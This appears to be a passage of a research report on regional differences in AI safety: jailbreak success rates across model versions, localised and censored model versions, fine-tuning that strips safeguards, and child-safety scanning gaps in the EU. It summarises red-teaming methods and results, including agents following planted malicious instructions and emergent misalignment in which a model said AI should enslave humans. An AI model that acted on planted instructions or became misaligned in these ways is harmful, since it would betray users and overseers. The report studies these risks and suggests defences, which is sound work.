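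The three models were also weak on different topics. Attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was the weakest on seven of the ten topics, including crime and fraud, but slightly the strongest on child safety. Fable 5 was the safest overall but the weakest on misinformation. A regulator in a country with only Opus 4.8 would have good reason to worry about cybercrime, while one in a country with Fable 5.1 should probably look at fraud first.

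### The part that refusals play

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave two generations of models from four companies the same 726 prompts. Professional testers had written the prompts, half of them with an image and half as text only. Annotators who didn't know which model had produced an answer then rated how harmful it was, and gave more than 82,000 ratings in total. These are the attack success rates for the older and the newer model in each pair:

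| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 9%, 27% | 30%, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 5%, 19% | 12%, 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 61%, 50% | 63%, 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 47%, 35% | 31%, 33% |

The GPT and Claude models became easier to attack. The Pixtral and Qwen models became slightly harder to attack, but every one of them was still easier to attack than any GPT or Claude model. GPT's added vulnerability came entirely from prompts with images, and testing with text alone would have shown a small improvement.

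The first round had 17 annotators and the second had 12, and a difference in how strict the two groups were could account for part of the drift. The paper's main text also gives lower first-round figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than the full results do. If the lower figures are right, the decline was steeper than the table shows.

Differences in refusal rates explain some of this result. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, and a model that refuses almost everything will look very safe on a test like this. Developers have commercial reasons to reduce refusals, because unnecessary ones annoy paying customers, but doing so also lets some harmful requests through.

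Franco could separate how often each model answered from how often attacks succeeded when it did. Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attempts that got an answer, attacks that adapt over several tries succeeded at fairly similar rates of 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage against these attacks came from not answering. The differences remained large for single-try attacks, which succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Refusals therefore can't explain why Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against single-try attacks.

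An outside tester can't tell whether an empty reply comes from the model's weights or from a classifier, and only the classifier could be added to a region's older model.

### Why the studies disagree

Huang and colleagues found steady improvement while the other studies found setbacks, partly because they used different kinds of attack. Huang and colleagues used published attacks, which developers have on the whole learned from. Mitra and Franco had software devise attacks for each model, and Ford and colleagues wrote their own prompts. Developers have had less chance to train newer models against attacks like these. The UK AI Security Institute's experts also had to invent a new attack, and they still found the later system much harder to break, but they were testing biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else.

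How a study defines a successful jailbreak also changes its results. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing methods of judging jailbreaks on 330 human-labelled answers, all hard cases where the model hadn't plainly refused. The methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. A lenient judge counts a polite but useless reply as a success, and newer models that refuse less may produce more of these replies.

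Whether an older version is less safe probably also depends on how many updates behind it is. Over several generations, improvements tend to outweigh setbacks, so a version that is years behind is likely to be easier to attack with well-known methods. A single update can make a model more or less safe, and most regional delays are closer to a single update. Age alone is therefore a poor guide, and a company that wants to know whether its older regional version is less safe has to test and compare the two versions on each topic.

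### Attacks rarely carry over between generations

One worry about old snapshots is that known attacks accumulate. How serious this is depends on whether an attack built for one version works on another.

Mitra tested this by replaying each generation's attacks on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the replayed attacks produced a harmful answer, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation they were built for. They succeeded least often on Gemma 4, at 1.4% to 2.8%. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, they produced harmful answers less often than the plain requests in the table above. That comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts cover topics in different proportions, but it suggests that an attack tailored to one generation can be useless or even counterproductive on the next.

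Attacks that people invent for the newest model mostly won't work in a region that still uses an old snapshot, so the danger there grows slowly once attackers elsewhere have moved on. But every attack they found while the old model was current keeps working in that region after the rest of the world has upgraded. An old model that few people attacked when it was current may therefore be quite safe, and a formerly popular one much less so.

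The low figures describe how often a finished prompt, such as one copied from a forum, carries over to another generation. An attacker who has the tools can search for a new prompt instead. Mitra's search took about four hours a run and found successful attacks against all four generations.

Many more of the replayed attacks avoided a refusal than produced harmful answers. On Gemma 3, 44% to 46% avoided a refusal, but most of the answers were judged harmless. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which made attacks appear to carry over 6 to 16 times as often as they did.

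### Mistakes in ordinary use

An old model can also harm people when no one is trying to misuse it. If a programmer asks for a login page and the model writes one with a security hole, the hole may expose thousands of customers.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 short programs. The study covered three successive releases per family, 119 tasks and five programming languages. The researchers separately tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. The prompts did not mention security, as ordinary users' prompts often don't.

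In every family, the newest release wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the oldest. The share that worked but were insecure is more informative, because people are likely to use those programs. For OpenAI's main models, this share fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's, it fell from about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24%, then rose to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was hardly better than where it started, even though far more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked.

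Some weaknesses came back in newer models. In programs that worked, the GPT-5.6 models sometimes made a kind of memory error that GPT-4o never made. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs untrusted input as a command, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper model in its family, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined most closely.

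At least one of these regressions occurred because the newer models wrote more elaborate code. When asked for a text search, earlier models wrote a plain one, but the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote one that accepted complex search patterns, which let an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer.

These are the closest measurements to the Emirati case, although they did not include GPT-5.2. That model came out between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote insecure programs at similar rates. So there is no sign here that programmers at an Emirati organisation got much less secure code in August than colleagues abroad who had GPT-5.6. They very likely would have got much less secure code if they had been using GPT-4o.

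### Whether late arrival protects people

Some people would say that a region benefits from getting a model late, because users elsewhere find its faults first and the company fixes them before the model reaches that region. Jourová's hope that Europeans would wait a few months and be surer of the technology rests on similar reasoning.

Countries that receive a model late can get a safer version or avoid early faults. Fable 5 had its new classifier when it returned in July, so a country that first received the model then would never have had the less protected version. GPT-5.6 reached Emirati customers at least seven weeks after its release, and by then FAR.AI had published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. OpenAI's dots, which launched on September 29 without access for Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, may be another case. If an agent that works unsupervised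 has serious faults, American subscribers will probably encounter them first.

Whether the delay helps depends on what people use while they wait. In a hypothetical example, a new model gives 12 harmful answers per 1,000 risky requests at launch, and fixes bring this down steadily to 4 over three months. With 1,000 such requests a month, a country that gets the model at once receives about 24 harmful answers in those three months. A country that uses an older model during that time receives fewer (18) if the older model gives 6 per 1,000, but more (30) if it gives 10. Franco's results include both situations. A country that stayed on Fable 5 when others moved to Fable 5.1 would have had a model that was harder to attack, while one that stayed on Opus 4.8 when others moved to Fable 5 would have had a model that was easier to attack.

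The argument also depends on the late region receiving the fixes. If the company ships the original snapshot there with the original safeguards, the model will still have its faults, and several months' worth of ways to exploit them will already have been published. Mitra's low carry-over rates don't apply in this case, because the attacks were built for that exact model.

Early users may not find the faults that matter to users who get the model later. Six months of use in English will reveal very little about how a model handles requests in Amharic, or about scams that depend on how a particular country's banks work. Users in a country with its own language may have to find many of the faults themselves, no matter when the model is released there.

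The closest thing to official support for delay is the UK AI Security Institute's discussion of an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can lengthen this buffer, giving governments and companies more time to prepare.

But the Institute is writing about keeping a capability from attackers everywhere, which a delay in one country doesn't do. Criminals abroad can use the new model against the country's hospitals and banks while defenders there still have the old one, so late arrival may make a country less safe from cyberattacks. The argument for delay is stronger for harms that begin with a local user's own conversation, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, because the delay protects local users from the new model's early faults. Nobody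 has published a comparison of incidents in countries that got a model early and countries that got it late.

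## Versions retrained or filtered to meet local law

A government that objects to some of a model's answers can allow the model on the condition that the company changes those answers. Companies have three main ways to change them, and each can cause other problems.

If a country banned information about abortion drugs, an AI company could put its model through more post-training, using examples in which the model declines to discuss the drugs. It could also add an instruction to the system prompt, or leave the model unchanged and run a separate filter that blocks requests or answers on the subject.

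A woman in that country then writes that she has taken misoprostol, which doctors prescribe for stomach ulcers as well as abortions, and that she is bleeding heavily. She needs to be told to go to a hospital, which the law presumably allows. A filter based on a list of drug names blocks her message before it reaches the model. A model with an instruction in its system prompt will probably recognise an emergency, but models don't follow such instructions every time, and users can sometimes persuade them to ignore them. A retrained model may answer her well if the trainers thought of cases like hers. Otherwise, it may have learned to avoid all related subjects, including ulcers and miscarriages, and the company will find out only if somebody tests for it.

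A company can delete a filter or an instruction in minutes, and both stay on its own servers. Retraining is harder to undo, and its effects go wherever the weights go, including countries without that law. But retraining can make a model better at a dialect or teach it a school curriculum, while a filter can only withhold content.

### OpenAI's rules for country versions

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what the company will and won't change for a particular country. The policy covers OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres and to provide citizens with a customised ChatGPT. The policy builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

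OpenAI commits to some limits in every deployment. It says it will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also says it will protect users' privacy.

OpenAI promises more for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also says people should have easy access to safety-critical information, which ought to include what the bleeding woman needs to know. If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark anything it adds.

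These promises conflict. An account of a country's history that omits a massacre has a different balance of facts, even with an honest notice. The notice does let readers know to look elsewhere, which helps a lot if they can.

The notice is also easier to guarantee with a filter than with retraining, because the software that removes a passage can display the notice too. If a model has learned not to bring up a subject, there is no removal to trigger a notice, so OpenAI would have to train the model to point out its own omissions. OpenAI gave no figures on how reliably its notices appear.

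The policy names only one country version, a pilot for students in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT to local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI's education programme starts high-school access with small pilots, developed with local leaders to check safety and fit with the curriculum. By May, ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 Estonian students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI (2026), but the company still described localising the tools as part of the next phase. Many of those students may therefore have been using something close to the standard product. In June, *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reported that Estonia had developed specialised chatbots with both OpenAI and Google. The University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how the tools affect learning, but their research won't necessarily show whether localisation has changed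 any safeguards.

### The reported version for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI officials had confirmed a fine-tuned ChatGPT was in development for use by the government of the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*).

Unnamed sources told Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company chaired by the Emirati president's brother, on a version that would suit the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not yet settled.

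Albergotti also reported that OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the Emirates, adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when it did so. This matches the published policy, though a consumer chatbot that followed the monarchy's line would not. The policy's promises about facts and notices cover only what OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so a version for civil servants might have to meet only the general limits. OpenAI could settle this by stating which promises apply to government versions. When it launched the programme in 2025, it said it wanted to spread "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

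There is no public sign that OpenAI has released the Emirati version. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, on government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes a first pilot in which AI helps check food imports and officials make the final decision. According to Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, the partnership began early in the year. Semafor published its story at about the same time, but the timing doesn't show that the two projects are connected. The Emirati inference residency option is also separate, since it limits customers to certain standard models.

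### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require these services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity.

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. People can use it through DeepSeek's app and website, or download the weights and run them anywhere. The two forms behave differently, but the difference depends on who runs the model, not where the user lives.

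In the official app, filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's status, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes its filtering system. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, judges the exchange against 11 standards, and the system uses the result to decide whether to withdraw the answer. One standard requires compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Most of the others concern ordinary harms such as fraud, drug-making, self-harm and false medical advice.

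The system that enforces local law is also one of the main safeguards, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without it. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, DeepSeek scored R1 at 89.3% safe with the system and 35.0% without it. Part of that gap comes from R1's poor results on copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which have little to do with danger. The score without the system rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek left R1's visible reasoning out of the assessment. Someone who installs R1 and shows users the reasoning may therefore expose them to harmful material that the final answer leaves out. DeepSeek recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service add a similar system.

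Downloading the weights does not remove R1's political censorship. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They removed any that three American models classified as unsafe, then kept those that R1 censored. For 97% of these, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused the rest outright.

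Naseh and colleagues had selected prompts that R1 censored, so they also ran a fairer test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. Because the test covered only sensitive subjects, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship.

R1 can also withhold information less obviously. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. A user of an app that hides the reasoning could not tell that it included material missing from the answer.

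A company can also filter questions before they reach the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive questions to Qwen3 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced error messages, which suggests such a filter was in place.

The amount of censorship also depends on the language of the question. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese but 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Chinese speaker in Singapore may therefore get more censorship than an English speaker in Shanghai using the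 same downloaded model.

### Worse code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence that political training can affect a model's unrelated work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the raw weights of DeepSeek's R1 so that no outside filter could affect the results.

Its researchers tested R1 on 50 programming tasks. The basic system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a few words about the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as that it was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model rated the security of each program, and was 91% accurate on the 85 ratings that a person checked.

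With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is about 8 percentage points, or almost 50% in CrowdStrike's relative terms. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program.

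The Tibet figure looks weaker on its own than beside the other results. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 programs. If the baseline also comes from 250, the 8-point gap is only about two standard errors, and one or two gaps that large would probably occur by chance among 120 comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the drops came with the subjects that China censors.

CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association made its code less secure. CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups.

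Results from a smaller model complicate that explanation. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found the same loss of security, often more extreme, in one based on Meta's Llama. But Naseh and colleagues tested that model on their 10,000 prompts and found censorship in only 0.15% of the answers. If both results are right, a model can lose nearly all of its visible censorship and still write worse code for Tibetans. The association may have survived in a subtler form, or the insecure code may have a different cause. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that removing a model's refusals also removes the side effects.

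CrowdStrike changed only the system prompt, and a few words about a place were enough to alter the quality of unrelated work. The result therefore also matters for companies that localise with a system prompt.

### The US government's tests

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested DeepSeek's models for ordinary safety failures as well as for censorship. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate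 or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The evaluator had an interest in the outcome. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "American AI dominates" when he announced the results. This interest is a reason to want other laboratories to repeat the tests, but not to dismiss differences this large.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' services, so its tests did not include DeepSeek's external filter. The results therefore apply to companies that install the model without adding safeguards. DeepSeek's own figures suggest that users of its official app would be better protected.

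The tests also don't show that the censorship caused the weak safeguards. DeepSeek may have put less work into resisting attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports this reading. It tested a later open-weight model from another Chinese developer subject to the same rules. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, and it refused most malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak.

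GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker in other areas. It never refused in ten tasks that involved developing exploits for real software flaws, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI's results are only indirect evidence because it did not measure the model's political censorship, but they suggest that a developer operating under strict content laws can still release a model that resists many attacks. CAISI warns that testing the same models through their developers' own services could give different results, especially on safeguards.

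### Retraining R1 to remove the censorship

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer the questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid. It released the result as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used these for further post-training. Perplexity reported that the model kept R1's reasoning ability.

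When Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,000 prompts to R1 1776, the retrained model, they found none of the censorship they had seen in R1. But its answers were not necessarily more accurate. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer nearly all of the prompts, and used two OpenAI models to judge which answer in each pair was more factual. One chose the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform.

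The size of the difference is uncertain because AI judges can also be wrong about obscure Chinese dissidents. Training a model to answer confidently on subjects it used to avoid could plausibly make it guess more too. Naseh and colleagues did not compare how the two models handled dangerous requests, the comparison that would matter most for safety.

Other groups have removed R1's censorship by editing or compressing its weights, and report little loss in benchmark performance. But Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. Both findings can be true, because a model can stop refusing to answer and still repeat the slant of its training data.

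### The "Italian version" of DeepSeek

The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (January 2026) reported the first country-specific version of DeepSeek's chatbot. Italy's competition authority had accused DeepSeek of not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot can produce false information, and DeepSeek had agreed to make changes.

Most of the changes are notices. DeepSeek agreed to show warnings and terms in Italian when a user's network address is in Italy or when the user writes in Italian. According to the legal network GALA, an extra warning also appears in conversations about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and money. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (April 2026) confirms that DeepSeek added permanent warnings below the chat window.

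DeepSeek also promised to reduce false answers through better training data, further post-training and access to outside sources. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the changes to the interface were fairly easy but the technical ones were "harder to guarantee". Italy has a regional version of the product, but there is no evidence that it has a regional model. None of the published commitments describes separate weights for Italy, so any improvement would presumably reach users everywhere.

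### Why narrow retraining can weaken other safeguards

The weights that help a model refuse to explain how to make a bomb also help it do everything else. Post-training adjusts these weights to reduce the model's errors on the new examples. If those examples contain no dangerous requests, the training won't correct any change that happens to weaken a refusal.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, is the classic demonstration that further training can weaken a model's safeguards. They removed most of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, with ten harmful training examples at a cost of less than $0.20. More relevant to localisation, training the model on ordinary, harmless instructions raised the share of harmful requests that it fully complied with from about 5% to over 30%. The model is long obsolete, but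 companies still adjust models in much the same way.

Naseh and colleagues ran the experiment closest to retraining for local law. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 examples of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With all 30, about 3% of the training data, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would have judged the retraining a success.

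The more Taiwan examples the researchers added, the more often the model censored questions on other politically sensitive subjects. The added examples also made it more likely to answer biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first, though those answers weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers did not test whether the model had become more willing to help with crime.

Betley, Tan and colleagues found a more alarming kind of spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which CrowdStrike cites in its explanation. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a company that tested only refusals could miss the damage.

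In the same study, a model trained on essentially the same insecure code did not become misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class. The effect of training seems to depend on the apparent reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A model trained to say openly that a law prevents an answer might therefore become less misaligned than one trained to pretend there is nothing to tell. No one has tested this on a country-specific version.

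How well safeguards survive retraining also depends on how carefully a company does it. Kim, Kwak and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that much of the damage to safeguards comes from poor technical choices, such as changing the weights too much at each step. With better settings, they reduced the rate of unsafe answers after retraining on harmless data from 16% to about 5%, without making the model less useful. Developers can also mix safety examples into the new training data or restore lost refusals afterwards.

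Retraining a model to meet local law doesn't necessarily weaken its other safeguards, but earlier safety results are unreliable until someone repeats the tests on the new weights. A company that adds a filter instead has fewer tests to repeat, because it has already tested the underlying model.

### For and against localisation

The best argument for localisation is that a standard model is already suited to one place, usually the United States. A student in Tallinn who writes about suicide needs an Estonian helpline number. A safeguard against drug dealing does little if it doesn't recognise the drug's local name. Local people are also more likely to know which scams and slurs are doing damage. OpenAI says governments consistently ask for more than a translated product.

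A company may also have to localise its model to operate legally in a country. If it refuses, the country may block its product, and people may move to one with fewer safeguards. Albergotti notes that users under strict censorship may choose open-weight chatbots that run on their own computers without restrictions. Those chatbots might answer questions about the government honestly, but they may also have no monitoring and few working refusals. Shah describes related reasoning about schools in Estonia, where officials considered a ban on chatbots impractical because students already used them for homework.

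The main argument against these versions is that governments also ban things that aren't harmful. A filter that hides a protest from the people whose government suppressed it may satisfy the law and still harm them. Companies also have to test each retrained version, and may do so less thoroughly for a small market. Once OpenAI has the tools to adapt ChatGPT to one government's politics, it can no longer tell the next government that doing so would be too difficult.

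Albergotti expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because models are unpredictable and users can jailbreak them. This could help people get around censorship, but the same unpredictability also makes safeguards less reliable.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each kind of change is considered separately. Teaching a model Estonian, or which pills Estonian pharmacies sell, is worth some risk to its other safeguards if the company repeats its safety tests in Estonian before release. For a legal ban, an outside filter with a visible notice is usually safer, because it doesn't change the model's weights and users can tell that something is missing. The filter still needs a person or a second model to review borderline cases, or it will block a woman's question about her bleeding. Training a model to present a government's opinions as its own is the hardest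 change to justify, because it risks the side effects of retraining and gives users no warning.

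## Safeguards that exist in some regions and not in others

A company can run the same weights in two countries and still protect people less in one of them. Sometimes a local law makes a safeguard legally risky, so the company delays it there or switches it off. In other cases, it adds a safeguard only where the law requires one.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began using a separate model to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, what times of day the user is active, usage patterns, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about.

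If the model estimates that a user may be a teenager, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual and violent role play, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also applies these limits when it is unsure of someone's age. An adult misclassified as a teenager can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

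OpenAI delayed the feature in the EU, promising to launch it there "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". It did not name the requirements, but the GDPR is the most likely one because it sets conditions on profiling people from their behaviour.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced when age prediction arrived in the EU. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, which has no clear date, describes it as coming to the EU "soon". By November 2026 the help page mentioned no exception for the EU. It also said that people in Italy who verified their age would be exempt from age prediction, which would be pointless if the feature didn't run there. So the feature had very probably reached the EU by then, after a delay of between a few weeks and about ten months.

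European teenagers had other protections in the meantime. Those who gave their real age at sign-up automatically got extra safeguards. Parents could set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive a notification if ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI had also added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. The teenagers without these protections were mainly those who had given a false age and whose parents hadn't set up parental controls.

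A hypothetical example illustrates the possible effect of the delay. In a group of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to teenagers, half of whom gave their real age. Without age prediction, only those 50 get the safeguards. A model that recognises 80% of the other 50 would protect 40 more. If it also mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers, it would restrict 45 adults until they verified their age. OpenAI's launch post gave no error rates, so the real balance could be much better or worse.

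### What happened when the EU's scanning exemption ended

The best-measured precedent comes from online messaging. For years, companies have scanned users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. Their software computes a fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Some companies also use classifiers to find new images or messages in which an adult is grooming a child.

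On December 21, 2020, the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, began to cover online messaging services as well as traditional phone companies. Lawmakers had not agreed in time on an exception for scanning. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox, Yubo and Snap said they would keep scanning anyway. Facebook appears to have stopped, judging by Safe Online's *12th SO Global Knowledge Exchange Webinar Recap July 2021* (2025), in which a participant asked about the company's "shutdown of reporting in the EU".

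NCMEC (2022), the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, collects companies' reports of suspected abuse and makes them available to police around the world. It compared the weeks before and after the change. Reports concerning the EU had fallen by 46% after three weeks, 51% after six weeks and 58% after 18 weeks. Its yearly totals show a similar drop:

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
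| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports for EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in the EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

The yearly fall in files and the 18-week fall in reports are both 58%, by coincidence. *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, from the American child protection charity Thorn, uses the fall in files, while other campaigners use the fall in reports.

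NCMEC acknowledges that other factors may have contributed, but the legal change is by far the most likely cause, because the drop began immediately and reports rose elsewhere. If EU reports had grown at the worldwide rate, there would have been about 1.41 million in 2021. The actual number was about 61% lower. The yearly figures include some months after July 2021, when a temporary exemption let companies scan again without the legal risk.

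These numbers measure reports, and nobody knows how many children were harmed because of the change. *EU Failure on Child Safety*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, argues that fewer reports mean less detection, not less abuse. That is surely right about a sudden fall this large, but it is harder to say how much useful evidence the police lost.

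Switzerland is outside the EU, but its police receive the same kind of reports. A spokesperson said just under 10% of about 9,000 reports in one year were criminally relevant. NCMEC reviewed the images and videos in the 2020 Swiss reports and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic child sexual abuse material, using a very conservative definition. The two figures measure slightly different things, since NCMEC counted only reports with images, and a report can contain an illegal image without giving police a case they can pursue.

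How much the EU lost depends heavily on the disputed share of reports that are useful. The EU had about 490,000 fewer reports in 2021 than in 2020. If a tenth of those would have been useful, police missed about 49,000 useful reports. If 63% would have been, they missed about 309,000.

### The second lapse, in 2026

The temporary exemption expired on April 3, 2026. The European Commission and the member states wanted to extend it to 2028, but the European Parliament could not settle on a position in time. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*.

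It was unclear whether the four companies were allowed to scan. *‘Irresponsible failure’* (2026), a press article republished by the IWF, described scanning as illegal from then on, while the charity's own account is that EU law did not explicitly prohibit it but gave no clear basis for it. *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’* (Tar, 2026) reported that lawyers called the situation a gray area and that the companies faced a greater risk of legal challenges.

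The EU restored the exemption on July 31, and it now runs until April 3, 2028. It is narrower than before because the Parliament excluded messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. That leaves out WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). France accepted the new exemption but recorded "serious concern" about this exclusion in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026).

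The second gap lasted 17 weeks, almost as long as the period NCMEC measured the first time. No comparable count of reports exists for it yet. Reports may well have fallen less this time because Meta, which owns Facebook, kept scanning. Smaller companies with less money for lawyers could still have stopped without announcing it.

The EU's scanning rules cover messages between people, so they don't necessarily apply to conversations with a chatbot. But an AI company that wants to check private chats for signs of abuse could face similar legal uncertainty. In both lapses, whether each company kept the safeguard depended on how much legal risk it would accept. A user in Lisbon could therefore lose a protection on one service and keep it on another, even though the same law applied to both.

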